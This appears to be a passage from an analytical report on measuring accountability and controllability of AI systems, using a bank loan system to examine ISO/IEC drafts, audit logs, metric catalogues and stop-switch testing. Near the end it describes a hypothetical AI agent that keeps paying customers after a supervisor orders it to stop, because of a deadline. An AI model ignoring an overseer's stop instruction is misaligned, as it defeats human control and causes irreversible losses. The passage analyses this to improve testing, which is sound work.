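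The ISO/IEC draft on quality models for AI does not adopt this idea and keeps accountability as it is in the general software model. The draft adds a quality called traceability for AI services, but the name is misleading. ISO/IEC define it as the degree to which a service's outcomes can be traced to or from its users' needs. At the bank, this would connect a quick loan decision with the customers' wish for one, but it would not identify who made the decision, even though the draft's sales page advertises "traceability of decisions and actions".

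The related guidance, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), refers evaluators to the 2016 measures for many qualities, from functional completeness to availability. Its section on transparency recommends that an AI system should have clear owners, who are accountable for its expected benefits and for informing the people concerned of its outcomes. This recommendation is more about responsibility for the system than about logs. It has no formula, and a yes/no check would probably be enough.

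### Logs for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as e-mail, databases or payment functions. If the bank replaced its loan system with an agent, most of the events in a week would be actions by the agent, and a measure of user activities would miss nearly all of them.

*Unique* tracing would also require a good identifier. A bank may run twenty copies of an agent under one account name, which creates the same problem as a shared password. The identifier would have to distinguish the copies and include the model version. It should probably also indicate on whose behalf the agent acts, since a clerk's instruction and a customer's request may lead to the same payment.

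*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) builds identity into its account of a tamper-evident audit trail. Such a trail makes later changes, deletions and gaps detectable, and it binds each entry to an identity, a decision point and a time. One common technique is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Each log entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

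hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 501. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later fingerprint.

Tampere University's course material says that a hash chain can't prevent deletions but reveals any deletion immediately. The second claim is slightly overstated, because someone who cuts off the last hundred entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. The bank should therefore keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the log's administrators can't change it.

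A hash chain also can't reveal an event that never entered it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured how often records are lost when several processes write to a ledger at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message, and with eight writers 31.32% did. These ledgers would score about 0.90 and 0.69 on the bank's completeness measure. Established database software would presumably lose far fewer records, so these rates are weak evidence about logs in general. They are still a good reason to run the completeness test at the busiest hour, because a tester who works through 300 applications while nobody else is using the system may get a perfect score from a log that drops a tenth of its entries under normal load.

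ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025) is a separate draft standard that went out for comments and approval. A common list of events that every AI system of a given kind must record would improve comparability more than any change to the formula, because two suppliers could no longer reach the same score with different denominators.

### Whether a complete log holds anyone to account

Recording every action an AI agent takes does not guarantee that the people affected can get an explanation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* finds that many agents' traces serve developers who want to reproduce a failure and evaluators who want to score a task. A tool history may show that the agent sent a message, but not which request authorized the recipient or who can retract it. A booking log may record the call to the airline's system even though the traveler never saw the final fare. Several of the agents kept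 detailed technical traces but no equivalent record for the person whose account or work they had changed.

Defenders of logging would go too far if they replied that nobody could be held to account without a log. *Auditable Agents* comes close to this claim, since it requires, for accountability, that an auditor can find the violations and the responsible parties from the log. But a court could make the bank liable for every loan its system issues, whoever or whatever approved it, without an audit trail. This may even be the better rule for customers, because their claims wouldn't depend on how well the bank keeps its records.

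Without a log, the bank couldn't show whether the supplier's model or a clerk's typing error caused a loss, so it couldn't pass responsibility on. It also couldn't find the other customers whom the same error affected. If the bank is liable to the customers in any case, it should write the list of required events itself, because it has a strong interest in a long list and the supplier has an interest in a short one.

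## Accountability as organizational practice

A bank can record every action of its loan system and still leave customers' complaints unanswered for a year. Whether a customer gets an answer depends on the bank's staff and procedures, so researchers have tried to measure those too. One group wrote a catalogue of metrics for cloud computing, and another later wrote one for AI systems.

### Metrics from cloud computing

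*Eliciting Metrics for Accountability of Cloud Systems* (Nuñez, Fernández-Gago and Luna, 2016) broadly defines an accountable organization as one that sets rules that satisfy internal and external criteria, acts on them, explains and justifies what it did, and remedies its failures. The paper divides accountability into seven attributes: transparency, verifiability, observability, liability, responsibility, remediability and attributability. Only attributability, which lets people assign an observation to a particular actor, resembles what ISO/IEC call accountability and measure through log completeness.

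An attribute such as remediability, the ability to correct faults and compensate the people they harmed, is too abstract to count. Nuñez and colleagues reached something countable in three stages:

1. They broke each attribute down into practices. Remediability requires notification, reparation and redress, and redress requires a procedure for handling complaints.
2. They looked for these practices in control frameworks, which are structured lists of safeguards that auditors already use. One privacy control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires an organization to answer complaints within a period that it has set itself.
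3. They picked out whatever in the control they could count or time, such as the response time, and defined a metric for it.

Nuñez and colleagues added the control frameworks because they found it difficult to derive metrics from the attributes alone. This made the work feasible, but the catalogue mostly covers what existing security and privacy frameworks already covered. Of the 124 controls they judged relevant, 88 relate to transparency and only 17 to liability.

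The result was a catalogue of 39 metrics, a third of which concern remedies and incidents. One is the mean time to respond to complaints, where Tᵢ is the response time for the i-th complaint and N is the number of complaints:

mean = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N) / N

The formula for mean response time has no rule for complaints that the bank never answers. Suppose the bank receives 50 complaints, answers 40 after five days each and throws away the other 10. If the tester leaves out the 10, the mean is five days, the same as if the bank had answered all 50 in that time. If she enters them as zeros, the mean falls to four days, so ignoring complaints improves the bank's score. The catalogue also measures the share of complaints that the organization reviewed, which is 40/50 = 0.8 here. A contract that uses either metric should use both.

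Another metric applies the Flesch Reading Ease test, a standard formula for how easy a text is to read:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and plain English usually scores between 60 and 70. A letter that reads "We said no." scores 119, even though it gives no reason for the refusal.

The number of complaints is also a metric, though it isn't clear whether more complaints are better or worse. An increase could mean that the bank makes more mistakes or that customers can find the complaint form more easily.

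### How far to trust a result

Fernandez-Gago and Nuñez (2015), in *Metrics for Accountability in the Cloud*, had already pointed out that such metrics measure the evidence for an attribute and not the attribute itself. Since evidence can be poor, Nuñez and colleagues attach a confidence level from 0 to 3 to every result. The level depends on who made the assessment and how:

| | Informal procedure | Structured procedure | Automated procedure |
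|---|---|---|---|
| Organization assesses itself | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third party assesses it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Customers or the public can verify it | 1 | 2 | 3 |

They call level 0 unreliable and level 1 insufficient, and recommend at least level 2. If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 3, the confidence level is the lower of the two numbers, except in the top left corner. A bank that assesses itself therefore can't get past level 1, however well it automates the procedure.

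A result is a pair (r, c), where r is the measured value and c is the confidence level. One result ranks at least as high as another only if both its value and its confidence are at least as high. Suppose a bank reports that it reviewed 95% of its complaints, with confidence 1, while an auditor finds that a competitor reviewed 90%, with confidence 2. Neither result ranks above the other. Companies therefore can't always be ranked, but this seems right, because nobody knows whether an audit would confirm the bank's 95%. Level 3 may be impossible for complaints, since the bank can't make its customers' files public.

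To validate the catalogue, Nuñez and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and a moderator revises it between rounds. They had considered using simulated data, but rejected this because calculating a metric doesn't show that it is valid. They shortened the method to two rounds, the first of which included a workshop. In August and September 2014 they gave the questionnaire to 18 IT security professionals, and they also ran an online survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that the metrics are meaningful and relevant averaged 4.07, and the statement that professionals can easily understand them averaged 3.71.

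These averages treat the steps of an ordinal scale as equal, although Nuñez and colleagues themselves warn against arithmetic on ordinal levels. A bigger weakness is that the experts judged descriptions of the metrics, not results from real providers. Their answers show that security professionals found the list sensible, but not that providers with good scores treat customers better. The experts' most common worry was that cloud providers wouldn't accept metrics that might expose their weaknesses.

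### The CSIRO catalogue

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, present the CSIRO catalogue for AI systems, which they compiled from existing literature. They searched for "accountability" and "accountable" in the titles of academic papers and kept 40 studies. They added 24 items of grey literature, meaning documents from outside academic publishing, such as government frameworks and company guidelines. One of them then sorted the practices they found under three criteria, and three others checked the result:

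| Criterion | Sub-criterion | Process metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Oversight | Roles and responsibilities; governance committee; organizational risk tolerance |
| Responsibility | Competence | Training; capability assessment |
| Auditability | Systematic oversight | Data provenance; model provenance; system provenance and logging |
| Auditability | Compliance checking | Auditing |
| Redressability | Redress by design | Incident reporting and response; built-in redundancy |

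Provenance here means a record of where something came from and how it changed. Each of the eleven process metrics describes something an organization should do. Xia and colleagues link them to *resource metrics*, which are the laws, guidelines and tools that help the organization do it, and to *product metrics*, which are the documents and system features that result. Some of these are metrics only in a loose sense, because a training certificate, for example, is evidence for a measure but is not itself a variable.

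*Roles and responsibilities* is a metric for responsibility. To meet it, the bank would name the people in charge of the loan system's design, operation, purchasing and legal compliance. If the supplier runs the system as an online service, the bank and the supplier would also have to divide these duties. This process produces contracts and job descriptions. Someone at the bank would then be responsible for the minimum chance of repayment that the system requires, and couldn't later shift that responsibility to the model.

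For auditability, the *auditing* metric covers internal and external audits. These should take place before deployment, after deployment and after any incident, and should examine the code and data, the system's outputs and the organization's procedures. The bank would also need a process for acting on the findings. The audits produce reports and certificates.

*Incident reporting and response* comes under redressability. Customers need a reporting channel they can find and use, such as an online form or a hotline. The bank needs a procedure for initial assessment, investigation and correction, and it should use the lessons to improve the system. This procedure produces a record of each incident and the bank's response.

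Each of these metrics requires several things but allows only one answer. If the bank has a hotline but never investigates what callers report, it isn't clear whether a tester should answer yes or no. Xia and colleagues admit that their metrics are mostly yes/no and may not capture the complexity of AI systems. They call for scores that reflect the quality and effectiveness of a process, and say they have begun to test the catalogue with users.

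No graded version of the catalogue seems to have followed. Kowald and colleagues, whose survey covers methods for evaluating accountability, describe the catalogue in one sentence and report no use of it. Newer lists have much the same form. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) contains an accountability checklist with items such as a defined escalation procedure for disputes over responsibility. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking responsibility charts, logs, reporting channels for auditors, and ways for users to contest a decision.

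The CSIRO catalogue is weakest on redress. Built-in redundancy means backup components that keep the system running when something fails. Xia and colleagues cite the two chips in Tesla's driving system as a model. A backup server may prevent some harm, but it provides no redress to a customer the bank wrongly refused. Only one of the eleven metrics therefore concerns the people affected, and it doesn't cover whether anyone received compensation. The search may have contributed to this gap, because it would have missed any paper on complaints or appeals that didn't have "accountability" in its title.

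### What project members say they answer for

A document that assigns responsibilities doesn't show that the people named in it feel responsible. In *Simultaneous pursuit of accountability for regulatory compliance, financial benefits, and societal impacts*, Miller (2025) asked people who had worked on AI projects what they were accountable for. The online survey ran in the United States in November 2023 and November 2024. It listed eleven options, from product quality and project efficiency to regulatory compliance and social impacts, and respondents could select all that applied. After Miller excluded people who had completed fewer than three AI projects and those who gave invalid answers, 164 responses remained.

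Respondents ticked an average of 3.71 of the eleven options. Some 64% said they were accountable for the system's transparency and usability, and 55% for product quality. Only 19% ticked regulatory compliance and 12% social impacts. Miller concludes that people hold fewer than half the accountabilities that her theoretical model assigns to their roles.

Some of her figures for individual roles seem too low. She writes that 29% of project owners and 12% of project managers claimed accountability for project efficiency, and rejects the hypothesis that most people in each role would. But for each option, the percentages for the three roles add up to roughly the share for the whole sample, so they must be shares of all 164 respondents, not of each role. Since 84 respondents were owners and 40 were managers, the correct figures are about 57% of owners and about half of managers. About a fifth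 of owners, not a tenth, claimed accountability for regulatory compliance.

A low average isn't necessarily a problem, because a project can divide the eleven duties among several people. It is a problem if nobody takes on one of the duties, but Miller couldn't test for this because she didn't survey different members of the same project. The answers were also self-reported, and 31% of respondents said they had taken part in both years.

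The bank could adapt the survey and give it to everyone who works on the loan system. If nobody ticks regulatory compliance, or if the compliance officer and the head of lending each name the other, the bank has found a gap that does not appear on its organization chart. This would test roles and responsibilities better than looking for a document, but it would not show whether anyone outside the bank can demand an answer.

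### Why the answers shouldn't be added up

Xia and colleagues don't define a total score, but readers may be inclined to add up the eleven yes/no answers. Two hypothetical banks could each get nine yeses with different gaps. North Bank has no governance committee and has never assessed its staff's competence. South Bank has a committee and has assessed its staff, but it has no incident reporting or redundancy.

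| | Responsibility | Auditability | Redressability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Bank | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 9 of 11 |
| South Bank | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 11 |

North Bank and South Bank each answer yes to nine of the eleven questions, so both score 82% and would pass if a contract required 80%. But a customer whom South Bank wrongly refuses has nowhere to complain, while North Bank's customers will probably never notice that it has no committee. The score doesn't show which of the 55 possible pairs of questions a bank answered no to.

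Adding up the answers also gives each criterion a weight that nobody chose. Responsibility counts for 5/11 of the total, auditability for 4/11 and redressability for 2/11, only because the literature yielded that many metrics for each. If a tester instead averages the shares for the three criteria, North Bank gets 0.87 and South Bank 0.67, even though their totals are tied.

She could also take the lowest of the three shares, much as Nuñez and colleagues do for confidence. North Bank would get 0.6 and South Bank 0. This prevents a bank from making up for missing redress with more training, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen item. If South Bank bought a backup server, its redressability would rise to 1 of 2 and its lowest share to 0.5, but its customers would still have nowhere to complain. She would do better to make a working complaint channel mandatory and report the other answers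 individually.

A more recent scheme has a similar gap, because it gives no rule for combining the results of its controls into a final decision. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an assessor choose the relevant qualities, select controls for them from a catalogue of 21, collect evidence and then reach a positive or negative decision. The assessor fixes in advance what counts as success. In the paper's example, an AI system that outlines tumors in medical scans passes the control for diverse data if the data include scanners from at least three manufacturers and certain types of image. This is better than a bare yes, because an expert can argue that three manufacturers are too few. The scheme covers reliability, transparency, fairness, privacy and robustness but not accountability, so the bank couldn't use it for that.

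### The relational objection

Metrics for organizations at least place accountability with organizations, which can owe people explanations, rather than with software. But a bank can set up a committee, run a training course and keep a log by itself, while accountability as Bovens defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) also requires a forum that can question the bank and impose consequences.

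Suppose two banks in different countries use the same loan system, with the same logs, staff training and complaint form. In one country, a financial ombudsman can demand the bank's records, order it to reconsider a refusal and fine it. The other country has no such office, its courts don't hear these cases, and customers can't switch banks. On Bovens's definition, only the bank that faces an ombudsman is accountable for its refusals. A formula based only on properties of the product must give both banks the same value, so no such formula can measure accountability. The argument also applies to most of the CSIRO process metrics, since the two banks have the same committees and records.

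ISO/IEC define accountability as traceability, which a product can have, but this only justifies the supplier's use of the word. "Auditability" would be a more suitable name. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as the characteristics, processes and design features of an AI system that make audits possible. If the contract promised auditability, the supplier could still commit to a number, and the bank would be less likely to mistake that number for an answer to its customers.

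The objection also helps with writing the contract. According to *FunnelAudit* (2026), an accountability relationship requires an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. For the loan system, these could be a refusal, the bank's published lending rules and the ombudsman, who has the power to order a new decision. A requirement that leaves out any of these is incomplete, even if its threshold is precise.

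### Counting what the relationship leaves behind

Under the relational objection, accountability cannot be measured from the product alone, but a relationship can still leave evidence that people can count. Political scientists have tried to count such evidence for governments. *The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) maps the intensity of an accountability process along three dimensions, which Kowald and colleagues describe as information, discussion, and consequences or sanctions. Accountability is high when the forum receives a lot of information, discusses it intensively with the actor, and has several opportunities to impose consequences.

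*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that these dimensions can vary independently. A bank may send long explanations to a regulator that never asks a question, or pay a fine without having explained anything. This is another reason not to add up the scores.

The cloud catalogue already includes some evidence of this kind, such as sanctions, incidents with damages and total compensation paid. The bank could add the share of disputed decisions it reversed and how quickly it disclosed its failures. These figures are better evidence of accountability than the existence of a committee, but they are easy to misread.

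Suppose North Bank and South Bank each wrongly refuse 500 customers in a year. At North Bank, 400 of them complain, and the bank reverses 320 refusals. South Bank hides its complaint form, so only 10 complain, and it reverses 9 refusals. South Bank can advertise a reversal rate of 90%, against 80% at North Bank, but North Bank has corrected 64% of its wrong refusals and South Bank only 1.8%. The measure should therefore be the share of all wrong refusals that a bank corrects, although neither bank knows how many wrong refusals it has made.

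An outside reviewer could estimate this by drawing a random sample of refusals and deciding each case again. To test the complaint procedure, a tester could submit fifty complaints about refusals she knows are wrong, without telling the clerks it is a test. She would record how many get a reason, how many get a correction, and how long this takes. Staged complaints can't show whether ordinary customers find the form, so the bank would need both methods.

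*LAAF* (2026), a framework for making language model applications accountable, goes too far when it states that no instrument exists to measure whether review meaningfully alters a system's outputs or whether incidents lead to recorded change. Reversal rates measure the effect of review crudely, and the bank can count the incidents that led to a change. Judging whether a change was meaningful is harder and would take a person who understands the case.

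Discussion is easy to overlook. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) models accountability as a series of states, including discussion and sanction, and applies the model to an audit of pymetrics, a company that makes hiring software. It presents the audit as a case done well, although the process left out the state for debate and discussion. The bank could use such a model to track how many complaints move from explanation to discussion, and then to a changed decision. If it sends 400 explanations and holds no discussions, it is not giving customers a chance to question it.

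Consequences can also show up in the system's behavior. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a follow-up to Gender Shades, a public audit of commercial software that classifies faces. Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again a year later and found that the companies named in the audit had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but a company the audit hadn't named showed no such improvement. The comparison covers only a few companies, and they may have had other reasons to improve. Still, it suggests that public criticism can work as a sanction, and that testing the product twice can measure its effect.

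The threat of a sanction is harder to count, because Bovens requires only that the actor *may* face consequences. If an ombudsman has never fined the bank, the bank may be behaving well because it fears a fine, or the ombudsman may be too weak to impose one. A tester can't stage a fine as she can stage a complaint, so she would have to check the ombudsman's legal powers and whether it has ever used them against another bank.

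## Controllability as the successful transfer of control

A regulator can fine the bank months after a bad run of loans, but only someone at the bank can stop the run while it is happening. ISO and IEC's technical specification on controllability, which appeared in April 2024, covers what the system must provide for this. ISO/IEC define controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in the functioning of an AI system, and they give two conditions for achieving it:

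- The system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

The loan system is controllable only if the supervisor's screen and switch both work. If the screen freezes, she doesn't know that she needs to stop the system, and if the switch fails, she can't stop it even though she can see the money going out.

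Neither condition requires the controller to be a person. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control, and count the second as an external agent. A program that halts approvals when losses rise could therefore be the controller. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a bank that meets both conditions may still have no person overseeing the system.

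### How control changes hands

The loan system has several control points, including the switch for automatic approval and a hold on outgoing payments. A *span of control* is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. The switch is enough to prevent new approvals, but a supervisor who also wants to stop payouts on loans already approved needs the payment hold as well.

Suppose a scheduling program normally operates both control points. An intervention would then go like this:

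1. The supervisor's screen shows 40 automatic approvals in five minutes, when ten would be normal.
2. The scheduling program releases the switch and the payment hold, which is a *disengagement* of control.
3. The supervisor takes them over, which is an *engagement* of control. The system may also confirm that she now has them.
4. She turns off automatic approval and holds the payments.
5. The system changes from "approving" to "stopped", and the screen shows the new state.
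6. Once the bank has found the error, she releases the control points and the program takes them over again.

The transfer of control consists of the disengagement and the engagement. It doesn't include using the controls, so a stop can fail even after a perfect transfer. The transfer itself can also fail. If the scheduling program doesn't fully release control of the switch, it may turn automatic approval back on at eight the next morning. A tester could count a transfer as successful if it leaves the supervisor with every control point in the span and the program with none, and finishes within an agreed time. With A successes in B attempts, the measure is X = A/B.

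The bank would have to specify the agreed time for a transfer. According to ISO/IEC's original purpose statement, a transfer should be easy to carry out within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The published text says only that this would be ideal, and doesn't define "reasonable" either.

ISO/IEC also define a *cost of control*, which covers the resources an intervention uses up and its effects on the outside world. The supervisor needs a few seconds to take over the switch. Keeping automatic approval off for an hour sends about 120 more applications to the clerks, which is 30 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The measurement should include this cost because a supervisor who knows about it may hesitate to press the switch.

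A controller can sometimes use an ordinary function instead of one dedicated to control. If the loan system had no switch, the supervisor could raise the minimum chance of repayment to 100%, which would stop nearly all automatic approvals. ISO/IEC accept such workarounds but consider control effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span and has acceptable side effects. With this workaround, payouts already approved would continue, and somebody would have to remember the old setting.

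### Safe states

A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose consequences are uncertain. ISO/IEC distinguish the safety of a state from whether the system operates as specified. In their example, a credit system that overestimates the risk of a loan and blocks the loan has failed to operate as specified, but this doesn't put it in an unsafe state.

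The applicant might disagree, since losing a loan to an error is surely an unwanted consequence for her. The contract therefore has to specify whose consequences count. The opposite case is more dangerous for the bank. If fraudsters learn which forged payslips produce a high estimate, the loan system will approve their applications as specified, and testing it against its specification will reveal no fault.

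ISO/IEC recommend defining states that mean something to the business, last long enough for testing, are visible to qualified people and can be reached through defined operations. The state "stopped" can easily meet all four criteria, but "approving too many bad loans" may not be visible until customers miss their payments.

### Four things to test

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024) turns the specification into a test plan. The tester needs a running system, test cases written for the control functions, and tools that can issue instructions, observe the system's reactions and calculate measures such as response times. She tests each control function that the requirements call for, as well as useful combinations of them. For each function, she can check four things:

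| Item | What the tester checks | Example in the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The system carries out a correct instruction and stays in its current state after an incorrect one | It stops for the supervisor, and it stays stopped when a clerk without permission tries to restart it |
| Duration | How long the whole process or one of its parts takes | Seconds from pressing the switch to the last payout, with the transfer of control timed separately |
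| Reliability | Whether the function behaves consistently, particularly during faults and unforeseen events | The switch still works after a server crash |
| Number of operations | How many operations the controller must carry out, including those for the transfer | Opening the control page, taking control and pressing the switch make three |

To check reliability, the tester can use *fault injection*, which means causing faults on purpose, for example by unplugging a server. This is the most valuable of the four checks for a stop function, because a supervisor is most likely to need to stop the system when something else has already gone wrong.

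The guidance contains no exact measurements and, like the measurement draft, sets no thresholds. ISO/IEC also allow the parties to use only some of the four checks. A supplier could therefore follow the guidance by testing only correctness, without reporting that a switch takes ten minutes. The guidance is due for revision.

The controllability specification also has a scale of controllability levels. ISO/IEC recommend establishing a system's level by testing the control functions specified for the level it is designed or required to reach. A system's level therefore depends at least partly on which functions it has. A bank that cares about speed should write a time limit into the contract rather than assume the level includes one.

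### User controllability and intervenability

In the quality model for AI systems, user controllability covers a user's timely intervention for any reason, while intervenability covers only an operator's intervention to prevent harm. For example, a clerk uses user controllability when taking an application out of automatic processing because the customer has phoned with a correction, but a supervisor needs intervenability to stop payouts to fraudsters.

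The same switch can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose it stops the loan system in two seconds. If the money leaves one second after each approval, the supervisor can prevent further payouts but can't recover any that went out before she noticed the problem. If the bank holds every payment for 30 minutes, she can also cancel the last 60 or so. The delay improves intervenability without any change to the switch. For a given loan, the operator is in time only if

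time to notice + time to act + time to stop < time until harm.

Of the three parts of the left side, a test of the software alone can establish only the time to stop, because the other two depend heavily on people. The right side depends on how the bank pays out its loans.

The December 2025 draft of the quality model places user controllability under interaction capability, next to qualities such as learnability. Intervenability is still under security, although it would arguably fit better under safety, which the draft lists separately. ISO/IEC define user controllability in terms of a user but explain it in terms of a controller, which need not be human. If the bank copied the draft into its contract, the supplier could argue that an automatic cut-off satisfies the requirement.

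The draft still needs some editing. For instance, a note on the definition of "control" is about social sustainability and the design of the physical realm, and seems to have come from another entry. The vote closed on March 12, 2026, and the European Committee for Standardization lists July 2027 as the publication date. The 2023 edition, which the new one will replace, already includes both qualities.

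### Undo and monitoring

The quality models define user controllability and intervenability but give no formula for either. The measurement draft for products in general has two older kinds of measure that come close, both of the form X = A/B. ISO/IEC list them under operability, as optional measures outside the recommended baseline:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring capability | Functions whose state users can monitor | Functions that could benefit from monitoring |
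| Undo capability | Tasks that offer undo or ask for confirmation | Tasks for which users could benefit from undo or confirmation |

Monitoring capability roughly matches the condition that a system shows its state to a controller. If the bank identifies eight functions worth monitoring and seven have a status display, X is 0.875. X counts all functions equally, so it would be the same whether the missing display belonged to the payout function or to a minor one, such as sending birthday greetings.

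Undo capability is a weaker proxy for whether the system carries out the controller's instructions, because it counts a confirmation prompt as much as a real undo. If five tasks in the loan system each show an "Are you sure?" prompt and none can be reversed, X is still 1. Adding such a prompt to the stop switch could raise the score but slow the stop, because the supervisor would have to perform one more operation.

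An evaluator may calculate both measures from design documents or a user manual, without running the product, so they are useful early in development, when a missing status display is still easy to add. But a product can also score 1 on both before anyone has tried to stop it. Duration and reliability under faults are closer to what the bank wants to know, but they take more work to test.

### A complete stop requirement

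"The loan system shall be controllable" can now become a requirement that a tester could work with. The bank would have to choose the numbers itself, and these are only an example:

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A supervisor presses the stop switch. The clock starts when her screen registers the press. |
| Stopped | No payment order leaves the system, even for loans approved before the press, and the screen shows "stopped". |
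| Load | The system is approving 20 loans a minute, twice as many as in the busiest minute on record. |
| Injected faults | The main network link to the screen fails; one of two approval servers crashes; the payment database becomes ten times slower; the log storage fills up. |
| Latency | The 99th percentile is at most two seconds. No stop takes longer than ten seconds. |
| Operations | The supervisor needs at most two, including any transfer of control. |
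| Restart | Automatic approval stays off until a supervisor turns it on. Attempts from a clerk's account have no effect. |
| Failed stop | If the system hasn't confirmed the stop after ten seconds, a separate payment gateway blocks all payment orders. |
| Trials | 300 without faults and 300 with each of the four faults, spread over at least ten days. |
| Pass | All 1,500 stops take at most two seconds. |

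The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of stops finish. An average would be less useful, because 99 stops of one second and one of 100 seconds average just under two seconds. At 20 loans a minute, an average of less than one loan goes out in two seconds, and about three go out in ten seconds.

If none of 300 stops is slow, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of slow stops below 1%, with 95% confidence and under the usual assumptions. The tester needs 300 trials for each of the five conditions, or 1,500 in total. If she split 300 trials among the conditions, a result with no slow stops would only support a rate below 4.9% for each, because each would get 60 trials. If none of the 1,500 stops is slow, together they support a rate below 0.2%, but only for a mixture in which four out of five stops happen during a fault.

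A rate of 1% may still be too high. If the supervisor uses the switch twice a year and 1% of stops are slow, the chance of at least one slow stop in ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The bank may accept this because the payment gateway limits the damage. Without the gateway, it would probably want many more trials.

The supplier could reasonably object to the pass rule, because a product ten times better than the contract requires would usually fail the test. If one in 1,000 of its stops is slow, the chance that all 1,500 trials succeed is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 22%. The parties could instead run 473 trials per condition and allow one slow stop in each condition, which still supports the 1% claim. The same product would then pass about 65% of the time, but the test would require 2,365 trials. With a script that stops and restarts the system every two minutes, this takes about 79 hours, compared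 with 50 for the original plan. Because the stops are scripted, these trials don't measure how quickly a real supervisor would react.

A two-minute trial also can't show that the system stays stopped. A server that restarts at night might load its old settings and resume approving loans. ISO/IEC call a state stable if the system's parameters and observable features stay the same, within a tolerance, for a specified period. The tester could check this by leaving the system stopped on ten nights and restarting the servers each time. Ten nights without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 26%, so she should also read the code that loads the settings.

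### States that nobody listed

ISO/IEC want designers to identify the states of a system and check that the list is complete, but concede that this can't be done entirely for systems such as those based on deep learning. Nobody can determine all possible outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. A tester therefore can't know the total number of states, which she would need to calculate the share from which the loan system can be stopped.

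This is less of a problem for stopping than it appears. A state in ISO/IEC's sense groups many internal conditions under one label, and the designers choose the labels. For the stop function, they can use just three, "approving", "stopping" and "stopped", whatever the model is calculating. The payment gateway can block a payment without any information about the model's internal conditions.

The same difficulty arises when the supervisor has to decide whether to press the switch. Suppose the model gives high estimates to everyone who names a certain defunct company as their employer. Nobody foresaw this, so the screen has no warning for it and shows "approving" in green. The stop function could pass all 1,500 trials even though the screen does not show the supervisor enough to control the system. A tester could plant ten such errors, without telling the supervisor what they are, and count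 how many the supervisor finds from the screen. This would measure whether the screen shows enough better than adding more states to the list would, although the tester can only plant errors they have thought of.

### Failed stops and irreversible effects

ISO/IEC warn that some side effects of a change of state can't be reversed, and they name material processing and manufacturing as areas that need care. Lending needs the same care. A bank may have a legal right to recover a payout, but a fraudster will have emptied the account before the bank can do so. The tester should therefore record how long the stop takes, how many payments leave after the stop button is pressed, and their total value. A three-second stop during which no payments leave is better for the bank than a one-second stop that lets through the largest loan of the day.

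Their suggestion for failed changes of state also needs care. A system that doesn't reach the intended state can return to the original one, for example through a reset, and then try again or stay there. This is sensible for a software update, but when a stop fails, the original state is the one in which the system approves loans, so returning to it restores the danger. The example requirement therefore requires payments to be blocked if a stop fails.

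Someone may also press stop while a loan is being processed, after the approval but before the payment order. ISO/IEC define an *atomic operation* as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If the supplier makes the payment order and its log entry one atomic operation, a stop can't produce a payment without a record, or a record of a payment that never happened. The customer may still have received a message that her loan is approved, which the bank will have to explain.

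### Systems that can stop but don't

ISO/IEC define an *out of control* state as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. The causes they list include interrupted communication, limited resources and security problems. This account fits the loan system because its model only calculates a number and cannot respond to the switch, so if the system doesn't stop, something between the switch and the payments is broken.

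Suppose the bank replaces the loan system with an AI agent that reads the supervisor's instructions as text, alongside a task description that includes clearing the day's applications by noon. At 11:50 the supervisor writes "stop all payouts". The agent receives the message and has the access it needs to stop, but it pays 30 more customers first. It could listen for the instruction and execute it, so on a literal reading it was never out of control. It also meets the condition for controllability, which requires only that a system can accept and carry out instructions.

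The definition could be read to cover an agent that receives an instruction and carries on regardless, but that reading hides a difference that matters for the repair. A technician can replace a broken network link, while the agent needs different instructions, different training or less access. The wider reading does have some support. Engineers describe ordinary software as unable to execute an instruction in a given situation when it doesn't execute it there. ISO/IEC's list of causes is also open-ended and includes "system defection", which probably means a defect but would fit the agent rather well.

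The test for correctness has a related gap. A system is supposed to stay in its current state when it receives an incorrect instruction, so an agent that treats a supervisor's valid instruction as a mistake and continues will appear to pass. The test plan therefore has to establish beforehand which instructions are valid. It should then measure the share of valid instructions that the system carries out in time, and count any other outcome as a failure regardless of cause.

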